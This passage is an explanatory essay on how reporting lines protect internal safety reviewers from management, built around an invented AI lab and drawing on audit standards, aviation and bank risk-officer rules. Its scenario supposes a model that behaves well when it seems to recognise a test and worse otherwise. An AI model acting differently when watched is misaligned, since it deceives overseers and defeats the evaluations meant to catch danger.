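# Reporting lines that protect a safety authority from the management it oversees

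## What a safety authority is and how management can influence it

A safety authority is a body inside an organisation that reviews management's decisions on safety grounds and, in some organisations, can block them. Aircraft makers, banks and space agencies all have such reviewers, under various titles. The reviewers often depend on the managers they review for their salaries, staff and information.

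A reporting line determines whom the head of a safety authority answers to, including who reads the findings, who can dismiss the head and who approves the budget. Internal auditors, who examine an organisation's own accounts and controls, have long argued about these arrangements, as have bank risk officers, the inspectors general of US government agencies and the oversight office of the United Nations. They worry about co-optation, in which a reviewer comes to serve the interests of those under review through fear, reward, dependence or a shared outlook.

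### Three parties in an invented laboratory

Suppose that several states jointly run an AI laboratory. Each state sends a representative to a council, which meets a few times a year and votes on the budget. The lab's management is a director-general and a handful of executives, who run it from day to day. The lab also has a safety authority, whose head must approve any training run above a set size before it can start.

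The director-general wants to start the lab's largest training run so far in March, has reserved the computing time, and has told the member states when to expect the result. In February the safety head's staff find that a smaller model, trained the same way, behaves well when it appears to recognise a test and noticeably worse otherwise. The safety head thinks the lab should delay the large run by three months.

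The council is poorly placed to judge any of this for itself, because its members have other jobs and are not in the building. *The Three Lines Model*, an explanatory paper from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional association, treats this as normal for governing bodies and counts two degrees of separation between an organisation's owners and what goes on inside it. The council can ask the director-general, but the director-general wants the run to go ahead. The council therefore depends on the safety head, so it matters what the director-general can do to the safety head.

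### Management's levers

Management can first influence a safety authority before any dispute arises, by choosing its head. A director-general who makes that appointment can pick someone agreeable and have no need to apply pressure later. After the appointment, management can use dismissal, pay and promotion. Documented cases from Boeing's factories show how these affect people whose job is to give approvals.

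The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers do some of its inspection and certification work through in-house units, whose members act for the FAA but are employed by the manufacturer. The FAA (2020) proposed $1.25 million in penalties against Boeing, alleging that employees in two such units had reported to managers outside the approved structure between November 2017 and July 2019, and that other managers had put undue pressure on unit members. According to the FAA, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure on Safety Oversight* (2020), managers harassed people to make them inspect faster, threatened to replace them, and refused a promotion interview to a well-qualified unit manager who had filed a report of undue pressure.

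Boeing later reorganised the management of its unit. An expert panel ordered by Congress reviewed the result in 2024, after more than 250 interviews. In the FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, the panel said it thought the new structure was better and left fewer openings for interference. But it still saw room for retaliation through salary, over which management kept some control, and through furlough ranking, the order in which a company sends staff home when work is short. The FAA (2025) has since described a case very close to the invented lab's. A Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the applicable standards.

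Management can also weaken the office without acting against its head, by withholding money, leaving posts vacant or restricting access to people and data. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), which investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, found an early example at NASA. In the early 1960s the human space flight programme funded the agency's Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance, and by 1963 the office had disappeared from the organisation charts. Budget cuts also suit management because a council that sees only the figure cannot easily tell whether a cut was meant to punish the office or to save money. In the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), 19 per cent of audit heads reported a budget cut in 2025, up from 11 per cent the year before, and most of those cuts presumably had nothing to do with audit findings.

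Management can also influence a safety authority by controlling its access to information. The safety head in the invented lab needs test results, logs and conversations with the engineers, all of which the director-general's staff control. The staff may be able to delay an answer without attracting the attention that a refusal would. The current audit standards, which the IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024) compares with the older ones, count both late answers to information requests and outright restrictions as interference.

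Management may also ask the authority to soften the wording of a report, leave out a paragraph or examine a different subject. An Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) survey of chief audit executives, who head internal audit departments, gives some idea of how often this happens. According to Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors*, 54.7 per cent had been directed at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 49 per cent had been directed to stay out of a high-risk area. Another finding was that 31.5 per cent had been ordered to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody else. The Journal of Accountancy gives the sample as 494 executives and describes those who reported pressure over findings as North American.

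Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* reports a lower figure from a much larger survey, conducted in 2015 among internal auditors in 166 countries. Of roughly 10,000 who answered the question, 23 per cent said that someone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding, and another 11 per cent preferred not to answer. Among heads of audit, 29 per cent reported such an instruction. The two surveys put differently worded questions to different populations, so the gap between 29 and 54.7 per cent may mean little. Both rely on auditors' own accounts, and neither measures how often auditors gave way.

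Rittenberg also asked where the pressure came from. Of the heads of audit who had felt it, 38 per cent named the chief executive, 25 per cent operations management and 24 per cent the chief financial officer. Among junior auditors, 44 per cent named their own audit department. Rittenberg suspects that inexperience and poor communication account for much of this, which is plausible. But heads of audit may also be passing pressure from above on to their staff, in which case protecting the head's post would do little for the people who write the first drafts.

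Finally, management can persuade the safety head, and may do so in good faith. The director-general and the safety head meet most days, eat in the same canteen, use the same vocabulary and probably both believe that the lab's work matters. Rittenberg notes that some of what auditors experience as pressure is honest disagreement about the facts or what they imply.

### Functional and administrative reporting

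Organisations commonly try to limit this influence by splitting the reporting line in two. Functional reporting covers the substance of the work: the mandate, the plan, the findings, appointment and dismissal. Administrative reporting covers daily matters such as expenses, leave and office services. In the invented lab, the safety head might report functionally to the council and administratively to the director-general. Professional standards for internal audit detail which matters belong under functional reporting.

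This split is now normal among auditors. The Internal Audit Foundation found that 85 per cent of its respondents reported functionally to an audit committee, a board or something similar. An audit committee is a small group, usually of board members independent of management, that receives auditors' reports. Only 4 per cent reported to such a body administratively, meaning for daily matters. Another 38 per cent reported administratively to the chief financial officer, 35 per cent to the chief executive or an equivalent, and the rest to other executives.

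Formally, this leaves management with only administrative matters, but in practice it can still influence the authority, mostly through the annual appraisal. In Rittenberg's survey, the board or its audit committee made the final decision on appointing the head of audit in 65 per cent of organisations, but management was ultimately responsible for evaluating that person's performance in 49 per cent (61 per cent in North America). One audit executive told Rittenberg that management usually writes the appraisal and the audit committee usually accepts it. A safety head in that position formally reports to a council but is evaluated by the director-general.

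### Checking afterwards and approving beforehand

An auditor reviews what management has done and reports on it. The safety head in the invented lab instead approves or rejects plans before they are carried out. A bank's chief risk officer, who measures and limits the risks the business takes, may have a similar task, as may an engineer who licenses a design.

The usual framework for these roles is the "three lines" model, which the IIA (2020) revised from the older "three lines of defence". The first line delivers the organisation's product and manages the risks of doing so; in the lab, this is the teams that train the models. The second line consists of risk specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which gives the governing body an independent opinion on whether the other arrangements work. The idea of applying the model to AI goes back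 at least to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the chief risk officer reports to the board on the level of risk, and the head of audit tells the board how far to trust that report.

Under this scheme, the lab's safety authority belongs mainly in the second line. The IIA says that second-line roles that form part of management's decisions are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". A chief risk officer who reports directly to the board gains some independence, but still takes part in running the organisation by setting limits and making risk decisions. Auditors keep their independence by staying out of such decisions and by not vouching for work they were recently responsible for. If the IIA is right, the lab's council also needs a third-line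 auditor, because a safety head who approved a run cannot credibly assure the council that the approval was sound.

That is an argument for adding an auditor, but a poor one for taking the approval power away, since an audit done after a dangerous run has finished may be too late to help. The Columbia board reached a similar view about waivers, the formal permissions to fly despite an unmet technical requirement. NASA's shuttle programme decided on its own waivers. In a briefing whose transcript SpaceRef published, board members said they wanted the programme to have to ask another entity, so that it would not be "deciding its own margins to operate". One of them, Wallace, added that this entity could stay inside NASA as long as it was separate from the people who had to meet the schedule.

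Timing also affects how much pressure management puts on a safety authority. An auditor's bad news embarrasses management about something already done, and management can dispute it for months. When an approver refuses, work stops that day, with computing time reserved and staff waiting. The approver has one small protection that the auditor lacks, because giving in usually means signing an approval that somebody may find later.

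### A simple decision rule

A small calculation with invented numbers helps show how these pressures combine.

The safety head has bad news and must choose between reporting it to the council and keeping quiet. Let q be the chance that management punishes candour and L the loss to the head if it does. Let p be the chance that concealment comes out and D the loss to the head in that event. V is the value the head puts on candour for its own sake, which includes whatever concern the head has for the people an unsafe run might hurt. Reporting is then worth V − qL to the head, and silence is worth −pD. The head reports when the first is greater than the second, that is, when

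qL < pD + V.

If q = 0.4, L = 10, p = 0.2, D = 10 and V = 1, the expected loss from candour is qL = 4. This exceeds pD + V = 3, so the head stays quiet. The lab could protect the post, for instance by taking the power of dismissal away from the director-general. If that lowers q to 0.1, qL falls to 1 and the head speaks up. Alternatively, the lab could leave the post as it is and open a direct line to the council, whose members could then question the head in private and compare the answers with what they hear elsewhere. If that raises p to 0.4, pD + V rises to 5 and the head also speaks up.

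| Arrangement | q | p | qL | pD + V | The safety head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 | 3 | stays quiet |
| Protected post | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | reports |
| Direct line to the council | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 5 | reports |

Either change reverses the result, and smaller changes than those in the table would be enough. With the other numbers fixed, the head reports once q drops below 0.3 or p rises above 0.3. Changes too small to work alone can also work together. With q at 0.33 and p at 0.25, the expected loss is 3.3 from reporting and 3.5 from silence, so the head reports. Management can offset a lower q by raising L. If punishment becomes rarer but four times as severe, with q at 0.1 and L at 40, the expected loss from reporting returns to 4 and the protected head stays silent.

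In practice, mild punishments seem to be more common than severe ones. In Rittenberg's survey, 33 per cent of respondents reported being excluded from meetings as a result of standing firm on an audit issue, and 18 per cent reported losing opportunities. Only 4 per cent reported budget cuts, and 1 per cent each reported demotion and pay cuts. These figures probably understate severe punishments, because auditors who have lost their jobs and left the profession are unlikely to fill in a survey of auditors. Exclusion from meetings is also worse for a safety head than it sounds, because it cuts off the information that would lead to the next finding.

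V matters too. In both 2020 Boeing cases, the FAA found that the unit members did their duty despite the alleged pressure and made sure that the aircraft conformed before issuing certificates. Some people will evidently tolerate a high q and L. It is hard to judge how many from enforcement cases, because a regulator is more likely to hear about an inspector who resisted than about one who signed.

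The rule takes the head, the office and the bad news as given, but management can influence all three. A director-general who controls the appointment can look for a candidate whose V is close to zero, or one who has never thought large training runs especially dangerous, and protecting the head's post then protects the wrong person. A director-general who controls the money can prevent the safety authority from finding any bad news. If it cannot afford to test the smaller model, it never makes the February finding, and even a completely candid head has nothing to report.

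Sincere agreement is harder to deal with. After two years of daily conversation with the lab's scientists, the safety head may look at the same test results and honestly believe they reflect a quirk of the test. The head isn't acting out of fear, so lowering q does nothing, and in a private meeting the head would confidently reassure the council. The lab can't simply keep the two sides apart either. The IIA warns even auditors that independence does not mean isolation, because a reviewer without regular contact loses touch with what the organisation is doing. The safety head also learns about the training runs from the same people who want them approved.

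## Reporting directly to a council or audit committee

The most direct way to protect the safety head in the invented lab is to have the head answer for the substance of the job to the council, or to a small committee of its members, instead of to the director-general. Internal auditors have written detailed rules for this kind of reporting line, and the current version is the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect in January 2025.

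### What the board and the head of audit must do

Principle 7 of the standards concerns independence, which the Institute defines as freedom from conditions that impair auditors' ability to work without bias. According to the principle, internal audit can serve its purpose only if its head reports directly to the board, is qualified, and ranks high enough in the organisation to work without interference. The term "board" includes a board of directors, an audit committee, a board of trustees or a group of elected officials, and it would also cover the lab's council.

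The board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of audit under Standard 7.1. Under Standard 6.3, it also approves the budget, the audit plan and the charter, which sets the audit office's mandate and reporting lines. It should ask both management and the head of audit whether restrictions on scope, access or resources are hindering the work. It should also meet the head of audit without senior management present at least once a year, and preferably every quarter.

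At least once a year, the head of audit must confirm to the board that the audit office is independent and describe any incident that may have impaired its independence, along with the safeguards against impairment. The Institute's examples of impairment include management trying to narrow a scope the board has approved, pressure to change a finding, and a budget too small for the work in the charter. A less obvious example is a head of audit who reports administratively to the chief financial officer and also audits the treasury, which that officer runs.

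Under Standard 8.1, if management and the head of audit disagree over scope or findings in a way that could affect the office's work, the head of audit must give the board the facts so that it can consider whether to intervene.

Under these rules, the lab's safety head could take the February finding directly to the council. The head would show the council the test results and explain why the director-general still wanted to go ahead. If the director-general's staff had withheld the test logs for three weeks, the head would report that too. But Standard 7.1 sets only a yearly deadline, so a head who wanted to avoid a quarrel could wait until the next annual confirmation to report the missing logs.

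An auditor who reports directly to the board still depends on others to act, because management remains responsible for acting on findings and the board may decide to leave a finding unaddressed. The safety head starts from a stronger position, because a refused training run waits unless somebody overrules the refusal, and the director-general has to ask the council to do so. A direct reporting line therefore means that the council decides appeals as well as receiving reports, and it will hear the director-general's side at least as fully as the safety head's.

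The standards bind auditors, but the Institute has no power over the boards that employ them. It therefore lists the duties of boards and executives as "essential conditions", which the head of audit must discuss with both. If either declines a condition, the head must explain, with examples, how its absence would affect the work, and should suggest alternatives. If all sides then agree that the condition is unnecessary, the head records the reasons and what will compensate for its absence. A head who disagrees may conclude that the office cannot conform to the standards, and should write down why and make the document available to an outside assessor. In effect, heads of audit negotiate their independence with the people it is supposed to constrain.

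### What an executive still controls

A head of audit still needs someone inside the organisation to handle daily matters. The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends the chief executive, because this administrative line gives the head access to senior managers and enough standing to challenge them. But according to the *2026 Pulse of Internal Audit*, the North American survey cited earlier, most audit heads in listed and privately held companies report administratively to the chief financial officer, as in the Institute's treasury example.

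The Institute's guidance on charters also counts the review of the head of audit's performance as administrative reporting, along with processes for approving the office's budgets and personnel administration. Standard 7.1 likewise leaves appraisal and pay to senior management, with "input" from the board. The board therefore decides whether the head keeps the job, but an executive sets the head's pay and decides what goes into the personnel file, which the board would probably read first if it considered removing the head.

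Management also has some influence over what the board hears. The head of audit must coordinate communications to the board with senior management, and must report possible impairments of independence to both the board and management, even when management caused them. The Institute also advises the head to tell management about private discussions with the board unless that would be inappropriate, for instance because the discussions concern an executive's misconduct. It wants the head and management to coordinate their reporting so that the board does not receive redundant or conflicting reports.

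This is reasonable advice for a routine quarterly report. It would have been bad advice in February, when the conflict between the two accounts was what the council most needed to see. Standard 8.1 does require the head to take a serious disagreement to the board, so the head has to judge when a disagreement is serious enough to report instead of smoothing it over. The director-general, who works in the next office, will offer an opinion on that.

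### From dual reporting to a direct line

Earlier versions of the rules more readily allowed the head of audit to have two superiors. The Institute of Internal Auditors' (IIA) *About the profession frequently asked questions* says the charter should establish independence through a dual reporting relationship. The head of audit reports to executives for, among other things, "assistance in establishing direction", and typically to the audit committee for strategic direction and accountability. The IIA's side-by-side comparison shows that the 2017 standards took a similar approach.

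| Subject | 2017 standards | 2024 standards |
|---|---|---|
| Route to independence | Direct access to management and the board, possibly through dual reporting | Direct accountability to the board, often with an administrative line to an executive |
| Appointment and removal | The board approves | The board authorises, after hearing from management |
| Pay | The board approves | Management decides, after hearing from the board |
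| Interference | The head discloses it to the board and discusses what it implies | The head reports incidents and safeguards in the annual confirmation |

The rewording changed less than it seems to. The 2017 standards already described functional reporting to the board as the effective way to achieve independence, and the Institute still expects an executive to handle the administrative side. An organisation with a well-drafted dual reporting line in 2017 could probably have kept it in 2025 and changed only the terminology.

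The 2024 standards are weaker on pay than the 2017 text, which included approving the head's pay among its examples of functional reporting to a board. The change may only acknowledge common practice, since management already evaluated the head in about half of the organisations that Rittenberg surveyed. It also makes the 2026 *Pulse* figures harder to interpret, because the survey's questionnaire still treats the head's evaluation and pay as functional matters. An audit head whose chief executive decides both could therefore meet the 2024 standards without having functional reporting as the survey defines it. Some of the 85 per cent who said they reported functionally to a board or committee may have meant it in the weaker 2024 sense.

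### Public bodies

A laboratory owned by several states would be some kind of public body, and the Institute of Internal Auditors adjusts its guidance for such bodies. If the governing body can only set policy and has no authority to hire, dismiss or pay the head of audit, it should at least advise management on those decisions. Open-government laws may limit what the head of audit and the board can discuss in private, which the Institute's *How to Implement the Global Internal Audit Standards in the Public Sector* (2025) lists as an obstacle to talking frankly about senior management. The guide also warns that several layers of government, inside and outside the organisation, can place conflicting demands on the same auditor.

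Some public bodies have no board. The standards then allow the head of the organisation to count as the "board", so the direct reporting line leads to management. The Institute concedes that some public-sector arrangements fail its own test of independence, and recommends an audit committee of outside members as a safeguard.

These exceptions are common enough to matter. In the 2026 *Pulse*, 67 per cent of public-sector audit heads reported functionally to a board or committee, against 95 per cent in listed companies and in financial services. In Rittenberg's 2015 data, a board or committee made the final decision on appointing the head of audit in 49 per cent of public bodies and 81 per cent of financial firms. The lab at least has a council, but the agreement that set it up would determine whether council members could legally meet the safety head without a director-general's representative,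 or keep the minutes from the other governments' officials.

### Whether auditors are franker with a committee

The case for a direct line depends on people reporting bad news more freely to a body that did not cause it and can protect them from those who did. Regulators and professional bodies acted on this assumption for years without much evidence. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, observed that nobody had systematically tested it. In their experiment, 172 experienced internal auditors assessed fraud risk at different underlying levels, some reporting to management and others to the audit committee.

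Auditors gave the committee milder risk assessments than they gave management, although reporting to the committee was supposed to make them franker. They felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk to the committee than to management, and this led them to lower their assessments.

Norman and colleagues concluded that the audit committee itself can threaten auditors' independence. The Internal Audit Foundation, which distributes the study, connects this to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Together with new stock exchange rules, the act gave audit committees substantial authority over internal audit. A committee with enough power to protect an auditor can usually dismiss one too. A simpler reason may be that management can deal quietly with a warning it receives first, while a warning to the committee exposes executives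 in front of their own superiors, and the auditor has to keep working with those executives afterwards. Under the earlier decision rule, a direct line may raise both the chance of punishment and the chance that concealment comes out.

The experiment is limited because nobody's job depended on the answers, and auditors may choose their words more carefully before a formal body without hiding anything. But they reported feeling threatened too, which is hard to explain as politeness. Norman and colleagues also tried asking auditors to break the fraud assessment into components, but did not find the benefits they expected, so redesigning the assessment form may not help much.

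Their result applies most clearly to judgements, because it is easier to understate a risk rating than to leave a missing invoice out of a report. The test scores in the lab's February finding would be facts, but the chance that they point to a real danger would be an estimate. A nervous safety head could report every score accurately and still understate the danger to the council by calling it "moderate".

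Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, studied a different source of pressure, the auditor's next job. Many companies use internal audit as a training ground, where promising employees spend a few years before moving into management. Seventy-nine experienced auditors read a case about a major investment that management and the audit committee viewed differently, rated the business risks, and then made a recommendation. The experiment varied the reporting line and whether the company used audit as a training ground.

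Where it did not, the reporting line made no significant difference to the risk ratings, but where it did, auditors who reported to management rated the risks more in line with management's wishes than auditors who reported to the committee. This is the best experimental support for the direct line among these studies. Reporting to the committee seems to have helped when management had something to offer the auditors, which suggests that a safety authority would need a direct line most if its staff hoped to move to the lab's research teams.

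Auditors in training-ground companies gave more favourable recommendations, as management would have liked. Unexpectedly, auditors also recommended the investment more favourably to the committee than to management. So a committee could protect the risk ratings and still receive more favourable advice. The study had 79 participants, about twenty in each of four combinations of conditions, so this unexpected result could be chance. But it resembles what Norman and colleagues found eight years earlier with a larger group and a different task.

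De Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam (2011) tested whether a better relationship with the audit committee would make chief internal auditors more willing to report to it in *Internal Audit Involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*. They sent a case to all 300 certified internal auditors in Australia's professional institute, and 117 replied. In the case, an internal audit employee at a construction company discovers a serious breakdown in the company's risk procedures. The breakdown is not financial, so the external auditors are unlikely to notice it, and reporting it could hurt the performance assessments of the people responsible. The chief internal auditor is supposed to tell the audit committee, and respondents judged how willing an auditor in that position would be to do so.

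De Zwaan and colleagues varied whether the chief internal auditor had a strong relationship with an effective committee or a weaker one. They also varied whether the auditor had only reviewed the risk procedures or had also made decisions about risk and imposed procedures on the business. They expected the strong relationship to make reporting more likely, especially where the auditor had stayed out of the decisions, but it made no detectable difference at either level of involvement. Respondents did think that auditors who had helped to run the risk procedures would be less willing to report that the procedures had failed.

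Every version of the case included a line to a committee, so this does not show that such a line is useless. The company also had a strong board throughout, which may have left little for a closer relationship to improve, and respondents were predicting what someone else would do. The result on involvement is more worrying for the lab. A safety head who approves a run and later learns that the approval was a mistake has to report their own error to the council. Auditors are supposed to avoid that position but often do not. In the 2026 *Pulse*, 86 per cent of audit heads had responsibilities outside audit, and 34 per cent were responsible for enterprise risk management, the same subject as in the Australian case. Under Standard 7.1, when a head of audit temporarily runs such an area, an independent third party has to review it during that time and for twelve months afterwards.

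### Earlier research and surveys of auditors

Earlier research offers audit committees a little more support. According to de Zwaan and colleagues, Gul and Subramaniam (1994) found some evidence that internal auditors can resist pressure from management where an audit committee exists, though a committee can exist without the auditors reporting to it. De Zwaan and colleagues also draw on Adamec and others, who argue that a reporting line needs "substance", meaning that the committee hires, dismisses and pays the head of audit and often meets the head in private. The committee must also approve the audit budget and scope, and any support work the auditors do. The 2024 standards cover most of this list, but not pay.

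Surveys of auditors suggest that a direct line does not stop executives from pressuring them. Rittenberg found that 80 per cent of North American audit heads reported functionally to a board or audit committee in 2015. In the same year, he and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, published the survey, cited earlier, in which more than half of North American audit heads reported an instruction to omit or modify an important finding. They also interviewed heads of audit around the world and ran focus groups, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*. The instructions could have come at any point in a career, perhaps under an earlier employer with a worse arrangement. But with both figures this high, many auditors could have received such an instruction while they had a direct line.

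Regional comparisons don't show that a direct line reduces pressure on auditors either. In Rittenberg's global survey, functional reporting to a board or committee was most common in sub-Saharan Africa, at 87 per cent, and auditors there were also the most likely to report pressure to suppress or change a finding, at 31 per cent. East Asia and the Pacific had the lowest figures for both, at 62 and 15 per cent, although another 19 per cent of auditors there preferred not to answer the question about pressure. These figures can't establish whether a direct line protects auditors, because the seven regions differ in their laws, economies and habits of answering surveys. Auditors with a direct line may also notice or report more pressure because they can take it to the board.

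Even if a direct line doesn't reduce the number of improper instructions, it could be worth having if more auditors refused them, but none of these surveys measured refusals. In the interviews for *The Politics of Internal Auditing*, the book-length report of the 2015 survey, Rittenberg and Miller found that a strong relationship with the audit committee chair was a key factor in reducing the effects of pressure. This conflicts with the Australian experiment. The interviews may be closer to the truth, because a real chair can intervene, for example by telephoning the chief executive, while the experiment's participants only read a sentence in a questionnaire. But the interviews may also overstate the chair's help, since people who have come through a confrontation are likely to remember their allies fondly.

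### Committees without time or expertise

Even a willing committee may not meet soon enough to act on a finding. In the 2026 *Pulse*, 89 per cent of audit heads had attended every committee meeting in the previous year, but 38 per cent said their committee met four times a year, and another 10 per cent said it met less often. When meetings are thirteen weeks apart, a finding made at a random time waits six and a half weeks on average. That delay is usually acceptable for an audit of last year's purchasing. But if the lab's committee met in January and April, it would first discuss the February finding a month after the planned start of the run.

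If the safety head can refuse approval, a refused run waits until the committee meets, and the director-general pays for the idle computing time. This puts pressure on the council's members, who will receive urgent requests for an extra meeting or a vote by email, with little time to read anything. The Institute of Internal Auditors advises heads of audit to keep in touch with the board between meetings. The lab would also need a rule on who may overturn a refusal between meetings, because otherwise the chair will probably decide alone after a telephone call with the director-general.

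Lack of expertise is a harder problem because scheduling can't fix it. A committee of diplomats and finance officials cannot tell whether a model's odd behaviour is dangerous or a quirk of the test. It will want a second opinion, and most of the people qualified to give one work for the director-general. The committee may also overreact and treat a single troubling result as a scandal. A safety head who has seen this happen once will be tempted to wait until the evidence is beyond dispute before reporting a problem. Some of the auditors in Norman and colleagues' study may have lowered their ratings because they feared such an overreaction.

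### Committees that listen to management or dislike bad news

Rittenberg and Miller found many cases in which an audit committee failed to relieve the pressure on auditors. Some committees were formally independent, but the chairperson or the chief executive dominated them. According to Rittenberg, a good relationship with the chair protects the auditor fully only when the committee is independent in action as well as appearance. A committee can become dependent on management without any bad intent. Management usually prepares most of what members read, answers their questions between meetings and presents the plans that the auditor later criticises, so members have heard management's version several times before the head of audit speaks.

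Private meetings between the committee and the safety head are the usual remedy. If the head has to request one, the director-general can take the request as a sign that something is wrong. Holding a private session at the end of every ordinary meeting, which the Institute describes as common, avoids that signal. These sessions work only if members ask specific questions, such as which data the head asked for and did not get, because a general question like "Is there anything you'd like to raise?" is easy to answer with a no.

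Other committees in Rittenberg and Miller's cases did not want to hear bad news. Some committees apply pressure themselves. Of the heads of audit in Rittenberg's survey who had felt pressure to change a finding, 38 per cent named the chief executive as a source, 12 per cent the board of directors and 6 per cent the audit committee. But executives deal with auditors much more often than boards do, so the comparison may make boards look better than they are.

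Boards have their own reasons to dislike a finding. They approved the strategy, chose the chief executive and may have made promises based on both. The lab's council approved the money for the large training run, and its members have told ministers at home when to expect the result, so a three-month delay embarrasses them too. If they turn against the safety head, reporting directly to them offers no protection, because they can authorise the dismissal. Under the 2024 standards, a head of audit in this position can document the conditions that the board refuses to meet and make the record available to an external assessor, but may have been replaced by the time the assessor reads it.

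## Reporting to both the chief executive and the board: bank chief risk officers

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, bank regulators wanted risk officers whom chief executives could not ignore. They kept the chief risk officer (CRO) inside management, reporting to the chief executive, and added a second line to a board committee, rather than copying the auditors' direct line to the board. The lab's safety head does a job more like a CRO's than an auditor's. Banks also publish their losses, share prices and some executives' pay, so researchers can compare reporting lines with how the banks later fared, instead of relying on surveys and invented cases.

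### Risk officers before the crisis

Most banks had no chief risk officer (CRO) before 2008, according to *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012). They had a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer and had no influence on strategy. Large banks more often had a CRO, but the paper cites a survey of 20 large banks by Mongiardino and Plath, who found that in 2007 the CRO's position and reporting line gave too little access to the chief executive and the board.

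*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2010), an early draft of the same study, cites a survey of 500 senior managers who worked on risk at leading banks. Even after the crisis, 76 per cent felt that risk management was still stigmatised as a support function, and 45 per cent believed that their organisation's board lacked risk experience.

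A risk officer in this position could measure risks, report them and argue for limits, but other people made the decisions. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) describes how David Andrukonis, the risk manager at Freddie Mac, a US company that buys and guarantees mortgages, tried to alert senior management to the dangers of subprime loans but could not restrain management. The paper also cites Stulz's observation that risk management easily gets caught up in office politics once it moves beyond established quantitative models. The lab's safety head would face this problem most of the time, because there is no established model of how dangerous a large training run is.

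In a better-known case, Paul Moore, the former head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told a House of Commons committee in 2009 that he had warned the board about the bank growing too fast for its controls. He said the chief executive, James Crosby, had then dismissed him and given the job to a sales manager with no background in risk. Crosby rejected this account, and KPMG, the accounting firm HBOS hired to investigate, had already rejected Moore's allegations.

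By then HBOS had needed a rescue, and later criticism of its risk management did not depend on Moore's account. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013), in *An accident waiting to happen*, concluded that the central risk staff had low status compared with the operating divisions. It thought successive group risk directors were weakened by inexperience in risk and by knowing that their next promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. The experiment described earlier, on auditors in departments used as management training grounds, gave evidence of the same incentive.

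### What the rules now require

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the crisis, required large banks to have a board risk committee but did not explicitly require a CRO. The Federal Reserve added that requirement in rules it proposed in 2011, finalized in 2014 and applied from January 2015 (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*). The current text applies to banks' parent companies with assets of $100 billion or more (eCFR, *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*). The same reporting rule covers those with assets between $50 billion and $100 billion (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023).

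The chief risk officer (CRO) "must report directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer". The committee must deal only with risk, and must meet and receive the CRO's reports at least every quarter. Its chair must not have worked for the company in the previous three years or belong to a recent executive's immediate family. At least one member must have managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. The CRO's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks.

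This rule leaves open some of the most important questions, including who chooses, appraises and can dismiss the CRO, and what happens when the CRO's two superiors disagree. The CRO oversees the setting of risk limits but has no explicit power to stop a transaction. Under the neighbouring rules on liquidity, which concern a bank's ability to meet its payments, senior management approves new products and business lines.

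In the earlier decision rule, a second reporting line raises the chance that concealment is discovered, but does much less to lower the chance of being punished for reporting if the chief executive still controls the officer's career. The US rule may also discourage candour by making the CRO responsible for both reporting and resolving weaknesses in risk management. A report that a weakness has persisted is therefore partly an admission that the CRO has not resolved it. The Australian auditors in de Zwaan and colleagues' experiment expected people in that position to be less willing to speak up.

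The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, paid more attention to the career of the chief risk officer (CRO) in its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). It allowed formal reporting lines to vary, as long as the CRO could reach the board or its risk committee freely and meet it without executives present. The Committee said that the board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. If a CRO loses the post, the bank should announce it publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The Committee also said that the CRO should not run a business line or hold a second executive job such as chief financial officer. These are principles for national supervisors to apply, and some countries have applied them more strictly than others.

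In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted something close to the Basel position in 2014. Under its "heightened standards" guidelines, the board or risk committee decides on the head of risk's appointment, removal and pay. The guidelines are not regulations, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that a bank that ignores them can face an informal enforcement action, and then a public order if it doesn't fix the problem.

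The OCC (2025) has since proposed to apply these guidelines only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, up from $50 billion. According to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards Proposed Amendments* (2026), the number of covered banks would fall from 38 to 8. The OCC argues that the change would reduce regulatory burden and focus the guidelines on the banks that pose the greatest risk. It could still apply them to a smaller bank that it considers highly complex or unusually risky. Most of the 30 excluded banks would still have a CRO with two superiors under the Federal Reserve's rule, if their parent companies are large enough, but the OCC would no longer expect their boards to control the CRO's dismissal and pay.

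On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) completed new standards that direct examiners to material financial risks and limit reviews of past supervisory findings (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes this as a move away from concerns about process and documentation. The Federal Reserve's rule on dual reporting still stood in July 2026. But a reporting line is a matter of process until a loss occurs, so an examiner who finds that a CRO never meets the committee alone may now find it harder to justify a formal criticism.

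### Banks whose risk officer reported to the board
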